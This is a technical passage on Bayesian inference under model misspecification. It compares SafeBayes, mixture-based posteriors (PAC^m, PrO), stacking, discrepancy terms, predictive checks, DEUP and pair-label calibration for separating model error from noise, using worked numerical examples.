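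In the parabola example, with enough data, SafeBayes leaves the standard posterior unchanged. After n observations, the expected log loss of a parameter value drawn from the tempered posterior exceeds the best-fitting one's by about

[tr(JV⁻¹) + d/η] / (2n)

The first term comes from how much the estimate varies between data sets, and the second from the spread of the posterior. Only the second depends on the learning rate, and it shrinks as η grows. For the line with one free variance, d is 3 and tr(JV⁻¹) is 3.17, so after 1,000 observations the excess is 0.0031 nats with η = 1 and 0.0046 with η = 1/2. The randomized version therefore selects η = 1, the largest value in its grid. The same formula gives η = 1 in the threshold example. In both cases the noise estimate still includes the model's error.

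Grünwald and van Ommen suggest using SafeBayes as a diagnostic, since a learning rate well below 1 shows that something is wrong with the model. But the parabola example shows that a wrong model doesn't always produce a low learning rate. SafeBayes detects a posterior that fails to concentrate, and in this example the posterior concentrates almost exactly as a correct model's would. Its mixability gap after n observations is about 3.17/(2n) nats, compared with 3/(2n) for a correct model with three parameters.

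The disagreement that SafeBayes penalizes is sometimes useful. When the model of a fair coin allows only the chances 1/4 and 3/4, an evenly split posterior gives a perfect forecast, 0.21 bits per flip better than either value alone. SafeBayes doesn't reward this improvement, because both values have the same expected log loss and all learning rates therefore have the same expected score. Random variation in the data determines which rate is chosen.

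Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. A mixture that predicts well but consists of poor individual distributions is useless to someone who wants the parameter value with the smallest squared error. If the goal is the lowest log loss, Grünwald and van Ommen themselves recommend standard Bayes, even when hypercompression occurs. Masegosa goes further and treats concentration on a single parameter value as the fault to correct.

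## Fitting a mixture of models to its joint prediction

SafeBayes penalizes disagreement among a posterior's parameter values. Several other methods use that disagreement, because a mixture of wrong models can forecast better than any one of them. These methods score a mixture by the accuracy of its averaged forecast, so several models can keep weight in it no matter how much data is collected. The remaining disagreement sometimes shows where the model is wrong, but it can also be ordinary noise that the mixture represents as uncertainty about the parameters.

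### Scoring the averaged forecast

The standard posterior minimizes the first expression below. The new objective moves the average over members inside the logarithm:

Standard: −(1/n) Σ E_Q[ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] + KL(Q ‖ prior) / n

Joint: −(1/n) Σ ln E_Q[p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] + KL(Q ‖ prior) / n

*PAC^m-Bayes* (Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon, 2020) calls the average loss of the individual models the inferential loss, and the loss of their mixture the predictive loss. The difference between them is the mixability gap, which SafeBayes adds to the mixture's loss. If the model is correct, the same parameter value minimizes both losses in the long run.

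Suppose a coin has a 51% chance of heads, but the model allows only chances of 1/4 and 3/4. Let w be the weight on 3/4. The weighted average of the two values' log losses is linear in w, so its minimum is at one end, w = 1. The mixture forecasts heads with probability 1/4 + w/2, and the log loss of that forecast is a curve with its minimum at w = 0.52, where the forecast is exactly 51%. With unlimited data, the standard posterior therefore puts all its weight on 3/4, while the joint objective keeps weight on both values.

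A simple test shows whether mixing can help. If an analyst moves a small weight ε from the best-fitting parameter θ* to another value θ, the expected log loss changes by about

ε (1 − E[p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, θ*)])

Some mixture beats θ* if the expected ratio is above 1 for any θ. Otherwise none does, because the loss is convex in the weights. The requirement that the expected ratio be at most 1 for every θ is the central condition from the theory of SafeBayes, with a learning rate of 1. Mixtures therefore help in exactly the cases where that theory requires a smaller learning rate.

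### The best mixture in the threshold example

In the threshold example, θ* forecasts 1/2 everywhere, so the ratio is twice the probability θ gives the true label. A steep logistic curve that rises at x = 1/2 gives the true label a probability near 1 for three quarters of the inputs. Its expected ratio is about 1.5, so mixing helps.

The best mixture gives half its weight to this rising classifier and half to its mirror image, which falls at x = −1/2.

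| Input | True label | Rising classifier | Falling classifier | Average forecast | Log loss (nats) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1 bit |
| −1/2 to 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1 bit |

The average log loss is 0.347 nats, half that of the flat forecast. Every member is certain at every input, so the reported noise is zero, which is correct. The mutual information is one bit exactly where the forecast is still wrong, and it equals the excess risk at every input. (Logistic curves only approach these values as they become steeper.)

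The standard posterior would reject both classifiers. Each is confidently wrong on a quarter of the inputs, so its own log loss grows without limit as the curve steepens.

No other mixture does better, because a logistic curve can only rise, only fall or stay flat. Let f(x) be one member's probability of label 1. Take two outer inputs, u and −u, and any input v in the middle region. Since v lies between u and −u, f(v) is at least as large as the smaller of f(u) and f(−u). The larger is at most 1, so

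f(u) + f(−u) ≤ 1 + f(v)

Averaging over members preserves this inequality, so it also holds for the mixture's forecast. Let c be that forecast at v. The two outer forecasts then add up to at most 1 + c, so their average log loss is at least ln[2/(1 + c)]. The loss at v is −ln(1 − c). Adding the two gives at least

ln[2/(1 + c)] − ln(1 − c) = ln 2 − ln(1 − c²) ≥ ln 2

This holds for every choice of u and v, so the average outer loss and the average middle loss add up to at least ln 2. Since each region contains half the inputs, the overall average loss is at least ½ ln 2, or 0.347 nats.

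The proof also covers networks with one S-shaped hidden unit. The earlier ensemble of such networks, split evenly between two solutions, has a log loss of 0.405 nats. Training its members jointly could therefore improve its forecast without changing the model class.

### Stacking separately fitted models

Stacking is the simplest way to apply the joint objective when an analyst already has several models. Bayesian model averaging, the standard method, weights each model by its posterior probability, and with enough data it usually puts all the weight on the one closest to the truth. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, instead choose the weights w₁, …, w_K that maximize

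Σᵢ ln Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ | all the other data)

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Each model forecasts each observation without having been fitted to it, so a model cannot gain weight by memorizing the data. Refitting every model once per observation would be slow, so the method approximates those forecasts by reweighting draws from each model's full posterior.

In the first example in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, the data have a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidate models are normal distributions with the same variance and integer means from 1 to 8. Model averaging settles on the model with mean 3, which has a divergence of 0.08 nats from the true distribution. A mixture with 60% of its weight on that model and 40% on the model with mean 4 reduces the divergence to about 0.01 nats, but it still isn't exact because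 its variance is 1.24. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats the paper's warning that weighted averages of forecasts cannot reproduce every possible true distribution.

Model averaging also depends on how the analyst draws up the list of models. When Yao and colleagues added copies of the model with mean 4 and kept the sample at 15 observations, model averaging's forecasts got worse, while stacking's stayed the same apart from numerical error. When they generated data from 15 predictors and gave each candidate regression only one, stacking produced better forecasts than six alternatives, including model averaging and selecting a single model. With very small samples, though, the weights can be unstable, and the approximation was poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter.

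Stacking keeps disagreement between model classes, but each class still contributes its standard posterior. In the threshold example, logistic regression contributes a forecast of 1/2, and the two steep classifiers never appear. If the analyst adds a logistic regression with x² as an input, stacking can shift the weight to it and remove the error. A method has to fit the members jointly to find the steep classifiers within the original class.

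### Masegosa's diversity term

Masegosa starts from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a model's expected loss on new data using its loss on the training data. With high probability over the data, the bound holds for every distribution Q over the parameters at once, so one can search for the Q that makes it smallest. For the average of the members' losses, the answer is the standard posterior. Masegosa obtains a tighter bound on the mixture's loss by expanding the logarithm to second order, which leads to the objective

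E_Q[Lₙ(θ)] − V(Q) + KL(Q ‖ prior) / n

The diversity term V(Q) lowers the objective when members disagree. For each observation, it takes the variance, across members, of the probability they give to the actual outcome, and divides it by twice the square of the largest probability any member could give. It then averages the results over the data. In classification that largest probability is usually 1, so V(Q) is half the average variance.

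Masegosa proves that, with unlimited data, the Q that minimizes the bound forecasts at least as well as θ*, but leaves open when it does better. In the threshold example, it does no better. Let d be the distance between a member's probability and 1/2 at some input. Because the labels are symmetric, the member's average log loss exceeds ln 2 by the average of −½ ln(1 − 4d²), which is at least 2d². The diversity term subtracts at most ½d² on average. Any departure from the flat forecast therefore adds at least four times as much loss as the diversity term subtracts, so the posterior still concentrates on 1/2.

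A tighter version of the bound gives the variance more weight where the mixture's probability is low. Masegosa also applies both versions to ensembles with a fixed number of members. Without the diversity term, an ensemble of identical copies of the best single model minimizes the objective.

Masegosa isolated the effect of the term by starting all members of an ensemble from the same weights and training them on the same batches of images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a single network had a test log loss of 0.42 nats per image. An ensemble of three reached 0.41 with the first version and 0.35 with the tighter one. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding losses were 1.83, 1.81 and 1.76. The experiment does not show whether the term improves on ordinary deep ensembles, whose members start from different seeds.

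The ensembles did badly in a control experiment where the model was correct. Their test log-likelihoods were about −2.5, compared with −1.4 for a single network. Only the versions of the new methods that approximate a posterior over all the weights closely match the standard methods' forecasts when the model is correct, though Masegosa describes the new methods in general as doing so.

### Scoring several draws at once

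Morningstar and colleagues approach the mixture's loss by sampling. They draw m parameter values from Q and score the average of their forecasts:

−(1/n) Σᵢ E[ln (1/m) Σⱼ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θⱼ)] + KL(Q ‖ prior) / n

This is the standard objective when m = 1, and its first term approaches the loss of the full mixture as m grows. The change takes about one line of code in existing software for approximate Bayesian inference. They prove a PAC-Bayes bound for any m, although one of its terms can grow with m.

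A small m still discourages confident disagreement between members. With the two steep classifiers and m = 2, both draws are the classifier that is wrong at a given outer input a quarter of the time. The penalty is then very large, which keeps the members' predictions from becoming completely certain.

In one example, the model is a bell curve with variance 1, and the data come from two wider bell curves far apart. After five observations, the standard posterior's forecast diverged from the true distribution by 9.6 bits. The new objective, with unlimited m, reduced this to 0.38 bits. More data would not help the standard posterior, because its divergence approaches 10 bits in the limit.

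They also trained networks with a fixed noise variance on 10,000 simulated points. The table gives the divergence of each forecast from the truth.

| What the model gets wrong | Standard objective | Masegosa's tighter version | PAC^m |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noise is larger than assumed | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| The noise varies with the input | 20.3 | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| The outcomes follow two separate curves | 14.2 | 11.6 | 0.15 |

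In the last case, the new objective reproduced both curves even though it approximated the posterior over the weights with a single Gaussian. On image completion tasks, forecasts first improved as m grew, then leveled off or got worse.

### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie and colleagues drop these approximations and define a posterior directly by the joint objective. Their predictively oriented (PrO) posterior is the distribution Q that minimizes

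η Σ S(P_Q, yᵢ) + KL(Q ‖ prior)

P_Q is the averaged forecast, and S is a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution. Log loss is one example. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is another. It compares distributions using a measure of similarity between outcomes and is less sensitive to outliers than log loss. In the theory, the learning rate η is about 1/√n, so 10,000 observations have the weight of roughly 100.

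They divide misspecified models by what mixing can achieve:

- Misspecification is trivial if no mixture scores better than the best single member.
- It is non-trivial if some mixture does.
- A model allows convex recovery if some mixture equals the true distribution. This is a special case of non-trivial misspecification.

The table applies these categories to earlier examples under log loss, with all figures in nats. "Error" is the average divergence of the forecast from the truth.

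| Example | Kind | Error of the best member | Error of the best mixture | Mutual information of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with standard deviation fixed at 1, data with 1/2 | Trivial | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Threshold example | Non-trivial | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Fair coin, model allows only 1/4 and 3/4 | Convex recovery | 0.14 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian with standard deviation fixed at 1, data with 3 | Convex recovery | 2.90 | 0 | 1.10 |

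Their main theorem compares the PrO posterior with a generalized posterior that uses the same score for individual members. It assumes independent data, a convex score, average scores that converge for all mixtures together, and a prior with enough probability near the best solutions. In large enough samples:

- If the model is correct, the PrO forecast is worse by at most about log(n)/√n.
- If misspecification is non-trivial, the PrO forecast has a strictly smaller expected divergence from the truth, and it approaches the best mixture.
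- If the model allows convex recovery, the PrO forecast approaches the truth.

For log loss the rate can be slower. When the model is correct, the smaller learning rate also makes the guaranteed bound on the distance between the posterior and the true parameter shrink more slowly, as n^(−1/4) instead of the usual n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, the bound after 10,000 observations is 1/10 instead of 1/100.

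Suppose the analyst uses log loss and reports a region that the forecast gives 95% probability. Another theorem shows that if the model allows convex recovery, the region's average chance of containing the next outcome approaches 95% as data accumulate. Without convex recovery, the forecast continues to differ from the truth, and McLatchie and colleagues say that it will generally not be calibrated.

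The PrO posterior may still improve coverage a great deal. In one test, a regression with 21 parameters predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness at different wavelengths. The standard posterior's intervals were overconfident above the 90% level, because high redshifts were more common than its bell curve implied. The PrO posterior's coverage was much closer to the stated level.

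### Regressions and golf putts

McLatchie and colleagues tested linear regression on 500 simulated observations with two inputs. The model assumed fixed coefficients and Gaussian noise of known size. In one version of the data, the noise had heavier tails than the model assumed. In a second, the coefficient of one input was +2 or −2 with equal probability for each observation. A third version had both problems.

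In the second version, an equal mixture of two regressions reproduces the data exactly, so convex recovery is possible. The PrO posterior recovered both coefficients, while the generalized posterior did not represent the two groups. The PrO posterior also predicted new data better in the third version, where no mixture reproduces the data exactly.

They describe the heavy tails as trivial misspecification, but whether misspecification is trivial depends on the score. Under log loss, the expected ratio in the test for mixing is infinite when the noise has tails as heavy as theirs, so some mixture beats the best single regression.

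They then fitted a logistic regression to 5,988 putts by professional golfers, with distance as the input. The standard posterior concentrated on one curve. The PrO posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, and its curves gave substantially different predictions for long putts. At middle distances, the estimated effect of an extra foot also fell into two groups. McLatchie and colleagues suggest that the data may contain two groups of golfers.

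The data alone cannot establish this, because each record is one success or failure at one distance. If half the golfers sink 30% of their putts from a given distance and the other half sink 70%, the records look the same as if everyone sank 50%. A single success curve that isn't logistic could therefore also produce two peaks, as in the threshold example, where one rule determines every label. Recording several putts by each golfer would distinguish the explanations.

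### Errors that mixing leaves in place

If each member predicts a mean of a + bx, the mixture predicts a mean of E[a] + E[b]x, which is also a straight line. Mixing therefore cannot improve the predicted mean beyond that of the best single line, whose average squared error is 0.0889 in the parabola example.

A mixture chosen by log loss can even make the mean worse. One example mixes the lines −1/6 + x and −1/6 − x, each with half the weight and a noise variance of 0.0156. The first line stays fairly close to the parabola where x is positive, and the second where x is negative. The mixture's divergence from the truth is below 0.9 nats, compared with 1.15 for the best single line, and its noise estimate is much closer to the true 0.01. But its mean is −1/6 everywhere, with an average squared error of 0.339, almost four times the minimum.

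Trivial misspecification usually leaves no lasting spread in the posterior. For example, if a Gaussian model assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the data have a standard deviation of 1/2, any mixture widens a forecast that is already too wide. The posterior therefore concentrates, and the model's reported noise variance stays at four times the true value.

Spread can also persist when the model is correct. Suppose a coin model allows every chance of heads between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior, and exactly half the flips are heads. The averaged forecast depends only on the mean of Q. The prior already has the best-fitting mean, 1/2, and incurs no penalty, so the PrO posterior under log loss equals the prior, and its mutual information stays at 0.28 bits however many flips there are. The proof by McLatchie and colleagues that PrO posteriors concentrate in correct models does not apply here,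 because it assumes that mixtures with similar forecasts have similar distributions over the parameters.

The PrO posterior also lacks the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues require of a generalized posterior. The score of each observation depends on the whole mixture, so a new observation changes how much every earlier one favors each parameter value. An analyst therefore cannot update an existing posterior using only the new data and has to return to the full data set.

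Computation is also harder, because the posterior has no formula even for simple models. McLatchie and colleagues approximate it with a set of parameter values, typically 16 to 64, that they update together. Each step moves every value in the direction that most improves the joint objective and adds a little random noise. They ran thousands of steps per experiment, and they say simple versions of the method are infeasible for models with many parameters.

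### Whether lasting spread is epistemic

McLatchie and colleagues regard spread that remains even with unlimited data as uncertainty caused by misspecification. They compare it to the Hubble tension, a disagreement between the universe's expansion rate as the standard cosmological model predicts it and the rate astronomers measure. More data of the same kind would not make cosmologists more confident in the model, so a posterior that keeps concentrating misrepresents their uncertainty.

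On the narrowest definition, such spread is not epistemic, because more data do not remove it. Excess risk gives a different answer in different cases. In the threshold example, the mutual information equals the excess risk at every input, so the label is right. When a model allows convex recovery, the excess risk goes to zero but the spread remains. The averaged forecast is then the true distribution, and its entropy is the true noise. By the usual decomposition,

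true noise = reported noise + mutual information

All of the reported epistemic variance is really noise. In the Gaussian example with data of standard deviation 3, the true noise variance is 9, but the best mixture reports a noise variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 8. The same effect appears in one of Masegosa's experiments, where the model's fixed noise was too small and the new posterior spread out the intercept of the line to compensate.

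A classification experiment by McLatchie and colleagues closely resembles the threshold example. They drew two inputs uniformly from a square centered on zero. The label is always 0 when the first input is negative and the second positive, and always 1 when the signs are reversed. In the other two quadrants, the label is a fair coin flip. A mixture of two steep logistic classifiers recovers this rule exactly. One predicts label 1 when the first input is positive, and the other predicts label 1 when the second input is negative. The classifiers disagree in the two quadrants where the label is random and agree in the other two.

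In both examples, the members are certain, half forecast one label and half the other, and the mixture reports one bit of ignorance and no noise. That bit is error in the threshold example, where adding x² would remove it, but in the four quadrants it is noise that no model can remove. Measures computed from the members' forecasts are identical in the two cases, but every label is 1 where the threshold classifiers disagree, while about half are 1 in the two random quadrants.

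## Modelling or measuring the error directly

Disagreement within a mixture can be either error or noise, but other remedies represent model error with a separate term. An analyst can add this term to the Bayesian model, or leave the model unchanged and estimate its error from further data.

### A discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed the best-known term of this kind in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). They were working with computer programs that simulate physical systems. Engineers tune such a program's parameters to match measurements, but even the best values leave a mismatch. Chkrebtii (2018) writes their equation in *Computer experiments and discrepancy* as

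y = ρ m(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here m(x, θ) is the simulator's output, ρ is an unknown scale factor and ε is noise. The discrepancy δ(x) is the part of reality that the simulator misses at input x. Its prior is a Gaussian process with mean zero, which spreads probability over smooth curves.

In the parabola example, the straight line takes the place of the simulator, with ρ = 1. With a suitable prior and enough data, the sum of the line and the discrepancy approaches the parabola, and the noise estimate falls from 0.0989 to the true 0.01. This happens because the larger model class contains the true function, so no model error remains to be counted as noise.

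The model can separate discrepancy from noise only because it assumes that the discrepancy changes smoothly with x and that the noise is independent across observations. If the true curve oscillated faster than the prior allows, the model would again treat the oscillations as noise. Shahmoradi (2018) warns in *Multilevel Bayesian Parameter Estimation in the Presence of Model Inadequacy* that people often confuse model inadequacy with aleatoric uncertainty because the two can have identical effects. Shahmoradi holds that all uncertainty is epistemic for a Bayesian, but still recommends modelling inadequacy and measurement error separately.

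A discrepancy term can correct the forecasts without correcting the parameters. *Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) shows this using the example of a machine that turns effort x into work. The machine would produce 0.65x without friction, but friction reduces its output to 0.65x / (1 + x/20). The simulator ignores friction and predicts θx. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 4, the best-fitting θ is about 0.57, and the standard posterior concentrates there instead of at 0.65.

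Adding a discrepancy makes the forecasts correct within the range of the data. But any slope can reproduce the true curve if the discrepancy makes up the difference, so the data determine only the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true θ only when they gave the discrepancy a realistic prior. An engineer might know, for example, that friction has almost no effect at very low effort, so the curve's slope near zero must be θ. According to *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), Kennedy and O'Hagan claimed that the discrepancy guards against overfitting θ. *Uncertainty quantification*, a talk that uses the same machine, calls the discrepancy "an appealing, but flawed, idea".

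Prior knowledge also matters for forecasts outside the data. Within the data, the discrepancy between the parabola and the flat line has a standard deviation of about 0.3. An analyst who used that figure for the prior would greatly underestimate the error at x = 2, where the line is off by 3.67.

### Misspecification as a prior belief

*True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) examines what a Bayesian would have to believe for the posterior to concentrate on the best-fitting value. It assumes that the distribution of the data is known exactly, as if the sample were unlimited. The parameter is a real quantity, such as the average effect of a treatment, and the model implies several equations that it should satisfy. When the model is wrong, no value satisfies them all.

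Suppose a model assumes that three methods must give the same estimate of an effect, but with unlimited data they give 9, 10 and 11. With equal weights, the best-fitting value is 10. If the true effect is θ, the methods have biases of 9 − θ, 10 − θ and 11 − θ. If the biases have independent normal priors with mean zero and variance c, and the prior on θ is flat, then the posterior for θ is normal with mean 10 and variance c/3.

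If c = 1, the standard deviation is 0.58, and no further data from the same methods would reduce it. The posterior concentrates on 10 only as c goes to zero, which means assuming in advance that the biases are negligible. The data contradict this assumption, since at least two of the methods must be biased.

Andrews and colleagues prove that this kind of concentration is fragile. Suppose the analyst gives 99% probability to biases with a standard deviation of 0.01 and 1% to biases with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates 9, 10 and 11 are practically impossible under the first option, so the posterior puts almost all its weight on the second and again has a standard deviation of 0.58. Concentration also fails if the prior on the biases has heavy tails, even as its scale goes to zero.

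They also derive an interval that doesn't require the analyst to choose c. In this example, the 95% interval is 10 ± 2.5. If the methods had given 7, 10 and 13, it would be 10 ± 7.5, because larger disagreement suggests larger biases. The interval has correct average coverage under every prior in the class they study, where the probability of a set of biases depends on their overall size but not their direction. A common alternative assumes a maximum size for the biases. If the sum of their squares can be at most 20, the possible values of θ are 10 ± 2.4 for the original estimates but only 10 ± 0.8 for 7, 10 and 13, so the range narrows as the evidence against the model grows.

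The paper is about quantities of interest, not forecasts or noise estimates, but it supports a Bayesian reply to the argument about misspecified models. A standard model gives zero probability to every distribution outside its class. The results of applying Bayes' rule, including the disappearance of epistemic uncertainty, follow correctly from that assumption. On this view, the fault is in the stated model, and an analyst who doubts it should give some probability to its being wrong.

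This reply is right about where the error enters, but it is hard to act on because the analyst has to describe how the model might be wrong, and that description can be wrong too. Where the data cannot separate the parameter from the bias, the answer also depends on the prior, however large the sample.

### Checking the stated model

An analyst can look for misspecification with a posterior predictive check, which compares a statistic of data simulated from the fitted model with the same statistic of the real data. A large difference shows that the model is missing something.

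In the threshold example, the analyst could sort the 1,000 observations by input and count how often neighboring labels differ. Data simulated from the fitted model have about 500 such changes, with a standard deviation of 16, while the real data have two. The same count in time order detects the alternation in the coin example, where the result changes 999 times in 1,000 flips.

For the parabola, a suitable statistic is the share of outcomes above the line when x is more than 0.8 away from zero. It is about 50% in the simulated data and nearly 100% in the real data.

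The result of a predictive check depends on the statistic. The number of heads doesn't show that the coin alternates, and the log likelihood, which some analysts use in these checks to set learning rates, doesn't detect the error in the parabola example. Andrews and colleagues note that in their setting the data imply a lower limit on the degree of misspecification but no upper limit. Predictive checks have the same limitation, since a model that passes may still have an error that the statistic doesn't detect.

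A failed check also doesn't measure how much of the reported noise is the model's own error. But it gives the analyst a reason to change the model, for example by adding x² as an input, and run the check again.

### Predicting the error with a second model

Lahlou and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and train another one to predict its errors. Their method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), estimates the excess risk, which they use as their definition of epistemic uncertainty. With a fixed training set it has four steps:

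1. Train the main model.
2. Calculate its loss on each example in a separate validation set.
3. Train a second model, the error predictor, to predict that loss from the input.
4. Subtract an estimate of the noise.

The result at input x is

u(x) = e(x) − a(x)

where e(x) is the predicted loss and a(x) is the noise estimate.

The last step determines whether the method works. The table shows it applied to the parabola model with one free variance, assuming a perfect error predictor and squared-error loss.

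| Input | Expected loss | Loss minus true noise | Loss minus the model's own noise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.121 | 0.111 | 0.022 |
| x = ±0.58 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.089 |
| x = ±1 | 0.454 | 0.444 | 0.355 |
| Average over inputs | 0.099 | 0.089 | 0 |

The squared error of the predicted mean equals the expected squared residual minus the true noise variance. Subtracting the model's own noise estimate instead gives zero on average, because that estimate already includes the error. If the model's variance depends on the input, the result is zero at every input. The noise estimate must therefore come from outside the model.

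Lahlou and colleagues suggest three ways to choose a(x), the estimate of the noise. In some problems, such as optimizing a deterministic function, the noise is known to be zero. In others, a researcher can measure the outcome several times at the same input and use the variance of the results. Otherwise, they set a(x) to zero, which makes u(x) an upper bound on the epistemic uncertainty. This bound can still rank inputs correctly if the noise is about the same everywhere.

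The DEUP paper illustrates its method with a Gaussian process fitted to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap, the true curve lies far outside the band of one standard deviation around the prediction. With five more points, the standard deviation was almost zero everywhere, so it gave no reason to explore the gap further. DEUP learned how the first model's reported variances related to its actual squared errors. Its estimates in the gap were much more reasonable, but it required validation data on those errors.

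When a system chooses its own data, each new point can serve as validation data before the main model trains on it. The errors change as the model learns, so the error predictor also receives information about the current training set, such as how many points lie near x and how much the members of an ensemble disagree there. In their tests, x alone was not enough to predict the error.

The experiments date from 2021 to 2023. In one, networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and then received pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten categories. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual loss was 0.43 for DEUP and 0.38 for a deep ensemble, the best of the four alternatives. The two methods were equally good at telling the house numbers from ordinary test images. In another experiment, the task was to find the maximum of a ten-dimensional function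 with many local peaks. A search guided by DEUP consistently found the maximum, while one guided by a Gaussian process got stuck.

These results show that a second model can predict errors usefully, but they don't test whether DEUP can separate error from noise. The function in the search had no noise, and the researchers set the noise to zero for the photographs. They left estimating noise without repeated measurements to future work. Jiménez and colleagues have since argued that epistemic uncertainty can't be fully estimated without access to the true distribution.

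Conformal prediction also uses a model's errors on held-out data, but to build prediction intervals. In its simplest form, an analyst finds the distance within which about 95% of the held-out errors fall, then extends the interval that far on either side of each new prediction. If the new data come from the same source as the held-out data, the intervals contain at least 95% of outcomes on average, even if the model is wrong. For the parabola and the flat line, the distance is about 0.58, and the intervals contain 99% of outcomes at x = 0 but only about a fifth at x = ±1. The intervals also do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because their width depends on the total error, and pure noise with the same spread would produce the same intervals.

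### Why one label per input is not enough

In the threshold example, a perfect error predictor would learn that logistic regression has a log loss of one bit at every input. It would learn the same thing if the labels were coin flips. DEUP then estimates one bit of epistemic uncertainty if the analyst assumes there is no noise and zero if the analyst assumes one bit of noise, and the losses are consistent with both assumptions.

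An analyst can avoid this problem here by looking at neighboring inputs, whose labels almost always agree. That works only if similar inputs have similar chances of label 1. Suppose instead that a single coin flip permanently fixed the label of each possible input. There is no noise, since an input's label never changes, but the labels of neighboring inputs are unrelated. If no input appears twice, the data look exactly like independent coin flips.

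*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 paper by Barber for the result that it is in general impossible to tell how close a forecast is to the true probabilities with one label per input and no assumptions about the true distribution.

A second label for the same input can show whether a model's reported noise is irreducible or comes from its own error. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast. Either every X-ray with this forecast is ambiguous, or half clearly show that a cast is needed and the rest clearly show that it isn't. If two doctors judge each X-ray independently, they disagree about half the time in the first case and never in the second.

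### Learning from pairs of labels

Let r(x) be the true probability of label 1 at input x. Two independent labels for that input are both 1 with probability r(x)². Over a group of inputs that all receive the same forecast, the variance of the true probabilities is therefore

Var(r) = P(both labels are 1) − P(a label is 1)²

If the forecast is calibrated, it equals the average of r in the group, so this variance is its average squared error. In the threshold example, both labels are 1 for half the inputs, which gives 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. This matches the actual error, since the forecast of 1/2 differs from every true probability by 1/2, and squaring that gives 1/4. For coin flips, both labels are 1 a quarter of the time, which gives 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.

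Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict both labels. It may "cheat" by looking at the first label before it predicts the second. If it already knows the true probabilities, the first label doesn't help. Otherwise, the first label provides information about the input that the model lacks. Their estimate of the squared error for a label y is

p(y | x) × [p(y | y, x) − p(y | x)]

where p(y | y, x) is the forecast for the second label after the first turned out to be y. In the threshold example, a model that can't use x at all could still learn that the second label always matches the first. It would then report 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/4, the correct squared error, even though its forecast of a single label is no better than before.

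The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H, in which at least 50 people labelled each of 10,000 photographs. They trained the models on two labels per image and used the full set of labels as the true probabilities. In a harder version, they added classes to make the labels more random and scrambled the central pixels. The other methods received the same two labels as separate examples. SNGP is a network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer.

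| Method | Reported epistemic variance | Actual squared error | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled in the harder version, but its reported epistemic variance did not change. The pair method with SNGP gave estimates close to the actual error in both versions, and it was as accurate as the ensemble on the original images.

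The method depends on calibrated forecasts of pairs of answers, which are harder to achieve when there are many possible answers. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make statements about the digits of π. They divided the probability of each statement by its probability after the model had seen the same statement as a first answer. For a calibrated model, this ratio is at most 1, and the chance that a statement is false is at most 1 minus the ratio. The model had not learned digit 2,506, and its statement that the digit is spelled "seven" had a ratio of 0.09. The limit on the chance of a false statement generally held across the tests, but a few malformed statements had ratios of 10,000 or more, which a calibrated model cannot produce.

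For yes-or-no outcomes, held-out pairs of labels for the same input can correct a poorly calibrated model. Johnson and colleagues prove that the resulting confidence intervals for the true probabilities are valid on average over inputs, without assumptions about the true distribution. Barber's impossibility result does not apply, because it assumes one label per input.

### Higher-order calibration

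Two labels per input are enough to estimate the variance of the true probabilities, and more labels give further details of their distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues consider models that predict a distribution of probabilities, as a posterior or an ensemble does. Such a model is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs with the same predicted distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. This is stricter than Hoarau's epistemic calibration, which tests only the mean.

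If a model is higher-order calibrated, its reported noise equals the true noise averaged over the inputs that receive the same forecast. The proof needs no assumptions about the data, and the model class doesn't have to contain the truth. In the threshold example, the calibrated forecast puts half its weight on a probability of 0 and half on a probability of 1. The expected entropy is zero, and the mutual information is one bit, which equals the excess risk of the averaged forecast. If the labels were coin flips, the calibrated forecast would put all its weight on a probability of 1/2.

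An analyst can add this property to an existing classifier. The method groups inputs by the classifier's forecast, collects k labels for each of many inputs in a group, and records each input's label proportions. The distribution of these proportions becomes the group's new forecast. With two classes, two labels per input are enough to estimate the average noise variance, but estimating the entropy takes more labels. The general guarantee requires about 100 labels per input to bring the average distance between the forecast and true probabilities down to five percentage points.

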